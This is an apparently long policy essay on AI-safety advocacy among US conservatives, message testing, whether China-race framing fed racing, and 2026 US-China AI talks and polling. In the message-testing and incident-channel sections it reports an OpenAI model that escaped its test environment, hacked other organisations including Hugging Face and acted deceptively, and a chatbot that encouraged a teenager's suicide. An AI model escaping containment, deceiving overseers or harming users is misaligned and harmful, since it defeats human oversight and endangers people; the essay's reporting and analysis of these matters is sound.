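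One reader noticed that the post never mentioned Christianity and asked how many ordinary conservatives the company had talked to. AE Studio answered that it was trying to persuade policymakers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives. That answer is fair for briefings, but those policymakers depend on voters and activists, many of whom had quite different worries about AI.

### Conservatives who were already worried

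Some conservatives did not need persuading. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called in *Politico* for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, more than a year before AE Studio pitched one to Republicans. AE Studio also cited Dean Ball, who later helped write Trump's AI plan. Ball argued that Republicans might be better suited than Democrats to the technical problem of alignment because they were less likely to add unrelated goals to a bill.

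AE Studio also hoped for support from Donald Trump and his circle. Trump had described "super duper AI" as both plausible and frightening, and his daughter Ivanka had endorsed Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". Musk had warned about AI for years and would have influence in the new administration. No other messengers could have reached as many Republican voters. But AE Studio called them "extremely high-variance characters", and voters who adopt a cause because of a leader may abandon it if he does. After Trump returned to office, there was no campaign against loss of control of AI, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, sided with the companies.

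Advocates could rely more on organisations that employed people from both parties. Such a group can send each office someone from its own party, who doesn't have to pretend to share its politics. By 2025 two groups that Woolf described as bipartisan, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, were working on AI safeguards in Washington. Mark Beall, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist, was chief executive of a third group, the Alliance for Secure AI.

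These groups had a way into Republican offices that most safety researchers lacked, but their effect is harder to judge. In July 2025 the Senate voted down a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Beall called the first such defeat he had seen the technology industry suffer in recent memory. But governors, union leaders and Bannon also fought the ban, and many of them would have done so even if no safety organisation had existed.

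### Children, work and faith

Conservatives who spoke about AI on their own initiative in 2025 often did not mention weapons or China. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the federal ban on state AI laws because it would have undone a child-protection law Texas had just passed. Paxton, who had been a teacher and school counsellor for more than twenty years, told Woolf that "it's really important that we don't beta-test on our kids". At a congressional hearing that September, the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy said a chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself and offered to write his suicide note.

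Religious conservatives had a further objection, which Steinhauser traced to the evangelical belief that God created people in his own image and gave them a special place on earth that nothing else should take. He thought this was the central issue for the right. Allen, who describes himself as a heterodox Christian, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors." Jeff Grenell, a pastor who teaches theology, lets his students use AI to outline a sermon but not to write it, because he believes the content should come from the preacher's mind and heart.

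People with these concerns wanted different things from government. Paxton wanted safeguards for children but otherwise hoped Texas would keep regulation light. Grenell and other ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down. A legislator concerned about children could support rules for chatbots without caring whether a model can copy itself. The religious objection applies to superintelligence itself, but it goes further than many safety researchers would. Someone who thinks nothing should surpass human beings would oppose even a perfectly obedient superintelligence, which some in the safety community hope to build.

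The National Conservatism conference in Washington that September brought many of these people together. It drew about 1,200 registered attendees, including many administration staff. Senator Josh Hawley spoke about unemployment, and others spoke about censorship and about transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Michael Toscano of the Family First Technology Initiative attacked the China argument, saying Americans were being asked to give up "a happier future for your children and grandchildren" to beat China. He suggested that conservatives work with labour unions. In his closing remarks, Bannon compared AI to a bottomless pit and said he did not want Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people, and the crowd applauded. Some of the conservatives the China argument was supposed to win over had come to see the rivalry as another reason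 to distrust the industry.

### Geoffrey Miller's talk

One speaker at the conference, Geoffrey Miller, came from the AI safety community. He was a conservative psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who had followed AI for 35 years. In his speech, published online as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he told the audience that artificial superintelligence would ruin humanity's chances of survival, as well as education, work, marriage and religion.

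Miller spent only a few minutes on extinction, because he had found many people strangely unconcerned about it. For the rest of the talk he assumed humanity survived and the industry got everything it wanted. AI tutors would then teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area, and young people used to artificial lovers would not want to marry a human. He compared superintelligent systems to immigrants who would take every job, multiply without limit and never assimilate. Families would live on welfare, which he estimated would cost $20 trillion a year, and could not count on AI companies to keep paying for it. He said the developers were building a false god.

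Miller asked for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence research, enforced by strict regulations and treaties. He also wanted people to treat the developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". To those who worried that China would go ahead, he answered that the two countries were racing off a cliff, that only the AI would win, and that Chinese leaders would not want to hand power to it either. Few safety advocates in Washington would have proposed a global treaty to a room of nationalists. Miller thought the talk went well and reported good questions and interest from conservative media. But the audience was already hostile to the industry, so its warm response does not show that he changed many minds.

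Some people in the safety community were unhappy with the talk. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the published text, liked the idea of appealing to conservatives in their own language but thought Miller had demonised much of the safety community along with the industry. Miller had counted Rationalists, members of the online movement in which much of AI safety grew up, among the followers of the new false religion. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the people who had worked hardest on technical safety and governance. Miller replied that regulation and treaties were not enough, that moral stigma was the main tool available, and that technical safety work often did little more than make AI companies look responsible. His criticism of the community was deliberate, since he thought the industry was using much of it.

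Another reader asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism, and thought it manipulative to pretend to. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and now considered himself an agnostic. He had no objection to modest genetic selection for health or intelligence. But he thought that atheists in the safety community had been too dismissive of religion to reach religious people, and that transhumanism had become mixed up with contempt for humanity. Miller is a conservative and the father of two toddlers, and he said so openly. But when he ended a passage on superintelligence with one of the Ten Commandments, he was appealing to a faith he did not hold. AE Studio's advice against feigned allegiance applies even to someone who has most other things in common with the group.

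In an online argument over press reports from the conference, one critic questioned how long such an alliance could last. The critic noted that many of the speakers' complaints were about chatbots with liberal opinions, and that a company could satisfy those speakers with a chatbot that shared their politics without making AI any safer. The critic also thought that the movement was loyal to Trump above all, so most of these allies would disappear if he told them AI was good. Others replied that an ally need not be a friend, and recalled that America had fought beside the Soviet Union in the Second World War. One was content for conservatives to oppose AGI for any reason.

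The critic was surely right about people whose only grievance is "woke" chatbots. The objection is weaker for people who fear for their jobs or their religion, because a chatbot with conservative opinions could still put them out of work. The dependence on Trump is a more general problem, but Toscano and others did not simply follow his views. They criticised AI at the conference even though Trump was promoting the industry.

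### What the message tests found

In the summer of 2026, the focus group firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in these dial tests turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they heard. Engagious held one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

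The researchers expected that they would have to start with problems people already worried about, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, before raising catastrophic risk and then regulation. They proposed six measures:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- a duty on laboratories to report incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
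- more say for citizens over data centres

In July, participants supported these measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. To make the catastrophe believable, the script cited warnings about it from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies building AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

That result should worry anyone who relied on the methods of 2023, when the signatures of company heads gave the *Statement on AI Risk* much of its authority. Engagious did not report why conservatives reacted as they did. They may have heard the warnings as advertising or simply disliked the men. A test from 2026 also cannot show how conservatives would have reacted three years earlier, when most people barely knew who Altman was.

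For the August round, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and some brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

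The incident may not be the only reason for the better response. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious published no scores, sample sizes or sponsor, so nobody outside the firm can judge how large the effects were. The firm seems to have written its summary as advice for people who want more regulation, which gives it an interest in finding a message that works. However, the summary does report a message that failed, unlike AE Studio's account of its briefings.

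Engagious did not have a conservative and a liberal deliver the same warning, so it did not directly test whether the messenger matters. The July round suggests that the wrong messenger can fail. The August round suggests that a real event can persuade conservatives even if no conservative vouches for it. A trusted messenger probably matters most when there is no such event to cite. Advocates in 2023 had none, and could offer little except the word of people who feared one.

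Conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly, even after hearing about AI's present and future dangers. They distrusted bureaucracy and responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation". They worried more than liberals did that other countries, especially China, would get chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, the kind of measure some safety advocates had advised colleagues to abandon after Trump's victory.

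## Did security framing feed a race?

The harshest critics of the security arguments think advocates made the danger worse by describing AI as a weapon and China as the enemy. They say this added to race dynamics, the pressure on rival companies or states to move faster and take less care because each fears the other will get there first. If they are right, winning votes from both parties would not be worth the added danger.

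The accusation comes in three versions, which need different evidence. The first is that security framing caused racing by leading governments and laboratories to move faster than they otherwise would have. Proving this would require finding decisions that changed because of what safety advocates said. The second is that the framing made racing respectable. Politicians and companies that already wanted to hurry could point to serious people, with no contract to win, who agreed that AI would settle the balance of power. The third is that advocates weakened their own position. After telling Congress that America must stay ahead, they had little to say when someone proposed getting further ahead by dropping safety rules. This could be true even of advocates who never changed a government's mind.

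### How fear of a race can start one

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described what he called the security dilemma. A country that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure the arms are for defence, so it arms too, and the first country then has more reason to feel unsafe than before. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in 1978, argued that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

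AI seems to meet both conditions. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its models design medicines or plan cyberattacks, and satellites can count missile silos but cannot measure what a model can do. Some strategists believe that the first country to build a very powerful system would gain lasting dominance. If they are right, a government that waits for proof of its rival's intentions may act too late.

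A mistaken belief that a rival is racing can start a race. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China has a crash programme to build AGI, and launch their own. In response, Chinese leaders who had been content to follow decide that they must compete. The American officials will feel vindicated, and historians will struggle to show that the officials were wrong.

In an example with invented numbers, America is 24 months from a powerful system and China is 36 months away. America plans to use its lead to spend 6 months on safety work before using the system, which it would finish in month 30, 6 months before China has its own. If American talk of a race alarms Beijing into speeding up by more than 6 months, China would have its system before America finishes the safety work.

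| Cut in China's time (invented) | China finishes in month | American lead | Time left after 6 months of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10 per cent | 32.4 | 8.4 months | 2.4 months |
| One sixth | 30 | 6 months | None |
| 25 per cent | 27 | 3 months | 3 months too few |

The plan can tolerate a cut of up to one sixth in China's time, which is the lead minus the safety work, divided by China's original time: (12 − 6) ÷ 36. If alarming China causes a smaller cut, America loses only some of its margin. If the cut is larger, America must either shorten the safety work or come second. Much of the quarrel over security framing is about how strongly China reacts, which nobody has measured.

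The table holds America's schedule fixed. If alarm shortened both countries' timelines by 25 per cent, America would have its system in month 18 and China in month 27. America's lead would be nine months, so the plan would still work. But the dangerous system would arrive six months sooner, leaving researchers six months less to learn how to control it. That would worry someone who fears loss of control, though not someone who cares only about beating China.

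### Who began the talk of a race

American companies and officials were talking about an AI race well before most safety advocates had visited a congressional office. Transformer's May 2026 history of the idea dates it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race. In the same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

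Others soon used the argument. In 2018, testifying to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The next year Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had pressed for a bigger budget, both won large military contracts.

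All of these people had products to sell, budgets to defend or regulators to keep away, so they had reason to want a race whether or not they believed AI could cause human extinction. They had been making the case for one for six years when the pause letter appeared. The charge that advocates caused the race in 2023 and 2024 therefore looks weak. The timing is a weaker defense of the people around the advocates, because some of them had been working on China policy since 2019.

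### Funders and officials

Open Philanthropy, whose grant launched CSET, also funded RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer groups these organisations with Schmidt and his Special Competitive Studies Project in a cluster that appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

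The people brought their ideas with them. After the release of ChatGPT, three beliefs became popular in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Safety researchers had debated all three for years, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses the last two at length. Someone who holds these beliefs will see a commercial rivalry as an emergency, because a country that finishes a year behind may never recover. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had returned to the subject of China.

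This is the best evidence that the safety community helped cause racing, though it has large gaps. Grants show who had access to officials, but nobody has published what the fellows advised. The export controls of October 2022 came before ChatGPT had made AGI a common subject in Washington. Biden's officials also wrote the reporting rules in his executive order on AI, so those who took AGI seriously favored some oversight as well as speed. The community seems to have supplied some of the reasons for urgency to an administration that already saw China as its main rival.

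Transformer belongs to this network too. Its article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also supports the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article criticizes technology companies much more harshly than it criticizes Open Philanthropy, so a reader could suspect bias. But it names Open Philanthropy's grantees as people who helped promote the race, which a writer protecting the funder would probably have left out.

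### An AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the boldest official proposal for a race. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the commission's members, one of whom, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded the same day with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete. He had searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of Helberg's claim and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that America race to build it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. Lovely objected that the commissioners wanted a wartime effort without having shown that China was racing, though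 he did not claim that it wasn't.

He also doubted that they understood what they were asking for. In a single sentence, they defined AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people in every domain and as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is a much harder goal. They referred to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. They had no plan for controlling the system they wanted America to build.

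Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defence officials and hawkish politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while America had dozens. Over the following decade the Soviet Union built enough missiles to catch up, which Lovely doesn't mention but which fits his warning.

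The commission is the most awkward case for advocates accused of making a race respectable. Samuel Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in 2023, and AE Studio was proposing an alignment programme on that scale to Republicans in the same month as the commission's report. Nobody has shown that the commissioners borrowed the idea, and the atomic bomb project is an obvious comparison for anyone who wants a lot of government money quickly. Still, a legislator who had already heard safety advocates invoke it would have found the commission's version less strange. Advocates used the comparison to convey seriousness, but it also evokes a secret programme to build a weapon before an enemy does.

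### What China wants

Most claims that China is racing rest on the State Council's 2017 plan. It calls for China's AI to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030 and sets a target of 1 trillion yuan for the industry. Lovely found the target only a little more ambitious than ordinary market forecasts, and far short of what anyone would expect from a machine that could do all human work. *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, suggests that China has already passed the target, although the two figures may not cover the same companies. The article is about factories, humanoid robots and smartphones.

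Later policy has the same emphasis. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. Private money is also scarcer than in the United States. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

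Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI is. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think it must have a body and act in the physical world. On that view, a country would gain little by putting all its money into ever larger language models. The physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, met Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024. He found them uninterested in an AI arms race and quietly confident that China could copy any American breakthrough a few years later and make more money from it.

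Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Public plans would not reveal a secret programme. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries. So China does compete in AI, for its economy and its army. Helberg and the commission implied that the state was also running a crash programme to reach AGI first, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

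Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because telling it could start such a race. A remark at a conference in Shanghai offers a little evidence for this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was there in July 2025 when the White House published Trump's AI plan, which opens by declaring that America is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the group that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark proves little about Beijing's decisions, and the declaration came from Trump's officials, not from safety advocates. Still, the remark describes how American talk of a race could draw China into one.

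### What winning would mean

The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a different objection in a comment on Lovely's article, and Lovely reprinted the comment in full. Gwern asked "What does winning look like?" if America races, China does not, and America gets AGI a year or two ahead. Everyone would then know that AGI is possible and have some idea how to build it, Gwern argued. Xi Jinping would declare an emergency, and China would begin to catch up, along with other countries.

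The winner would have perhaps a year of supremacy, and Gwern listed ways to use it. America could sabotage Chinese laboratories with massive cyberattacks, ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and authorise air strikes, license its own system to Beijing, or enjoy a year of very fast growth before facing rival systems anyway. Gwern thought a government unwilling to do any of these had no plan, and that asking the AGI for a better idea did not count as one. He thought the leaders of the original Manhattan Project should also have faced the question of how to use their lead once they knew Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programme.

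Aschenbrenner's proposal to spend the lead on safety would deal with only half the problem. In the invented example, six months of careful work gives America a system it can control, but China's system still arrives in month 36, and America's work does nothing to make that system safe. A lead protects against other countries' accidents only if the leader can persuade or force them to be careful too. Amodei's entente strategy offers a partial answer, since it would trade a share of the benefits for political reform and back the offer with force.

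In an early 2025 essay for the effective altruism community, a student of international relations made a broader attack on "AGI realism", Aschenbrenner's name for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. The student argued that better technology often fails to win wars because countries seldom fight with everything they have. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 despite having an economy almost 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's. The student also warned that other states tend to combine against a dominant power, so a push for American supremacy could provoke the resistance it was meant to overcome.

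The comparison with Afghanistan is a weak argument against anyone who expects superintelligence to transform war, as Aschenbrenner does. The student argued more convincingly that governments choose what to treat as a security threat, and can choose narrowly. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Americans worried mostly that the company was Chinese, when they could have worried that anyone could now download a capable model. The student recommended treating particular capabilities and practices, including unrestricted release, as threats and leaving ordinary progress alone. The student also thought export controls were compatible with negotiation. On this reasoning, the weapons list that advocates took to Congress in 2023 was close to the right approach, and the trouble came from treating the whole technology as a prize.

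*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also give reasons to avoid one. The paper assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. A state about to lose the race would then have every reason to attack before its rival finished. Haste would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its system. If the winner kept control, whoever ran the system would hold more power than a democracy could check.

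They concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it believes the other will too. In an invented example, a country scores 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back scores 4*p* on average and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. If racing alone scored 5 points instead of 3, holding back would never be better, however much the countries trusted each other.

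These scores show why talk might matter. A country holds back if it sees an 80 per cent chance that its rival will too, but races if it puts that chance at 50 per cent, even with the same technology. Race talk that lowers trust on both sides can therefore lead both into a race that neither prefers. But the argument works only if leaders agree that winning would be dangerous. Many people who wanted a race in 2024 did not believe in loss of control, so they would have scored a solo victory much higher.

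### The race as a case against rules

Talk of a race was most visible in fights over regulation. Opponents of California's SB 1047 used money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to run a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, bought television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan and tied every request to the rivalry, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks told Transformer.

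In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the bargain behind these campaigns the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules in exchange for a lead. He thinks they gain very little, because the lead does not last. By his figures, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He also disputes that dropping rules speeds up innovation, since clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors. And he argues that each country that loosens its rules leaves everyone more exposed to weapons, sabotage and systems that nobody can control. His case is strongest against giving up permanent protections for an advantage of a few months. It is weaker as an argument for any particular rule, because some rules do slow development, and his evidence about models does not show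 by how much.

Most of the companies and lobbyists in these campaigns did not get the security argument from safety advocates, so the campaigns are poor evidence that the framing caused anything. They are much better evidence for the charge that it left advocates unable to object. An advocate who has told a senator that America must stay ahead of China has accepted that the senator will judge the next bill by whether it keeps America ahead. The advocate can then defend the bill only by arguing that it costs little. Scott Alexander made exactly this argument for the modest laws of 2025. Geoffrey Miller, who had never relied on China to make his case, was free to tell the National Conservatism conference that the two countries were racing off a cliff.

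Objecting openly also became politically riskier. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, and conservatives accused him of schmoozing with Chinese officials. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, posted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. He was using the safety community's term to argue for American dominance. Advocates who had promoted safety as a way to beat China made that argument easier to make, though it would be unfair to blame them for how he used the term.

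### What advocates could say in their defence

Advocates accused of causing the race can fairly reply that the rivalry already existed. Both parties wanted to restrain China, the Pentagon wanted AI, and companies had been citing the race in requests for money since 2017. Congress would probably have heard about the race just as often if no safety advocate had mentioned it.

They can also point to the chip controls, which may have restored some of the time lost to alarm. In the invented example, suppose that controls lengthened China's 36 months by a fifth, to 43.2. Even if alarm then cut that by 25 per cent, to 32.4 months, America's lead of 8.4 months would still cover its safety work. But the controls also alarm Beijing, so they cannot delay China without also prompting it to speed up to some extent.

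The evidence on how much the controls slowed China is thin. In November 2026 Bessent claimed that Chinese chips were probably "many years behind" American ones. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build up their own. Bessent was defending his government's policy, and his two remarks support different conclusions about it. A country that turns down American chips to develop its own may lag now but become independent later, which is the outcome Flynn warned about in 2020.

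The last defence is that if advocates had stayed silent, they would have left the subject to hawks. The commission's report shows what a hawkish AI policy looks like when nobody involved asks how to control AI. In a White House that wanted to reach AGI first, an adviser who insisted on secure laboratories and tests for bioweapons was surely better than none. This defence is convincing for the narrow list of national-security concerns, which covers terrorists, spies and criminals and would make sense even if China did not exist. It is less convincing for the claim that America must win, because advocates could have attended the same meetings without making that claim.

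### Rivals at the table

Talk of a race does not seem to have made cooperation impossible. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides could discuss guardrails because the Chinese were "substantially behind us", according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). This is the most useful form of the argument for a lead, that a country that feels safely ahead can risk talking. But the summit also eased the pressure, as the United States relaxed some controls on chips such as the H200 and China suspended its own export controls on rare earths, according to DigiChina's Stanford forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they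 left unresolved*.

That month the Carnegie Endowment (2026) advised the two governments to keep the talks narrow and to begin with how to test models for extreme risks. It compared such tests to car crash tests, except that a model can change after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. Neither country had settled on testing methods, so their scientists would have something to exchange without revealing how to build a better model.

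The first session took place in the United States in September as part of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent led the U.S. side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

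The incident channel comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the four senators' framework. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had done something similar to the American company Hugging Face that July. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones were bad enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the chip controls in Biden's White House, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any agreement.

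*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent telling a New York audience on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Preventing misunderstanding is the standard remedy for a security dilemma. In the scored example, this means raising each side's estimate of how likely the other is to hold back.

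Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting out chips took effect. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not run major military operations by itself. The agreement is thin, and VOA reported that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that China's Xinhua news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, noted that the Americans had not explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. It added that Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, to keep decisions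 about nuclear weapons in human hands.

According to Frudd (2026), in the *Epoch Times* article *Bessent*, Trump described the result as "joint guardrails" but added, "whoever wins SI wins". If he meant this, he values racing alone far more than Katzke and Futerman assumed, and in their terms he is still playing a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent also kept the issues separate, saying that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

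The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported from Taiwan. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief and long one of Washington's leading China hawks, said America was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) noted that Trump was due to meet Xi within days, for the fourth time that year. Military officers from both countries had also met in November to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters and communicate in a crisis.

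In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in China's Caixin on 24 November 2026, Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss a harder subject, what developers must do before they release a system. This would be awkward for American negotiators, who would be asking Beijing to accept duties that their president has refused to impose at home. Trump's June 2026 order forbids the government to require a licence or clearance before release.

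## Did support stay bipartisan?

At the end of 2026, most voters in both parties still wanted the government to regulate AI, but Democrats had overtaken Republicans as the more worried party. In Congress, Republicans and Democrats kept proposing rules together, but none of their main proposals on catastrophic risk had become law by the November elections. President Trump cancelled the rules he inherited and later asked AI companies to police themselves.

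### How worried each party's voters were

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who answered "more concerned than excited", as reported in Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

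| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More worried party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | Democrats, by 7 |

In 2023, Republican voters were clearly more uneasy about AI than Democratic voters. Advocates who worried about looking left-wing had a receptive audience among conservative voters, even if they knew few conservatives.

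Most of the later change in opinion came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45 to 63 per cent, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with partisan sorting, though it has not gone far. A seven-point gap is small compared with the gap of more than 50 points on global warming in 2021.

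Pew's question is also a poor measure of fear of catastrophe, since someone who worries only about losing a job counts as concerned. Worry about jobs probably explains part of the change. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58 per cent in 2024 to 75 per cent in 2026, while the share of Republicans stayed close to 70 per cent.

Democrats also replaced Republicans as the party more doubtful that the government could regulate AI well. In 2024, when Biden was president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in its ability to do so, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. In February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61 per cent for Republicans and 74 per cent for Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats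 now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported a similar gap from a survey taken two months after Trump returned to office, in which 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and only 36 per cent trusted their own country.

Many people apparently answered a question about AI by thinking of the president. That is a problem for anyone proposing a powerful new regulator, because half the country will distrust it at any given time, and which half will depend on who is president.

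### Support for rules

Majorities of both parties have backed AI regulation since 2023. In a Fox News poll of registered voters that year, 82 per cent of Democrats and 71 per cent of Republicans said it was "very" or "somewhat" important for the federal government to regulate AI. But in a Pew survey that August, 39 per cent of Republicans feared that regulation of generative AI would go too far, compared with a quarter of Democrats, according to Governing.

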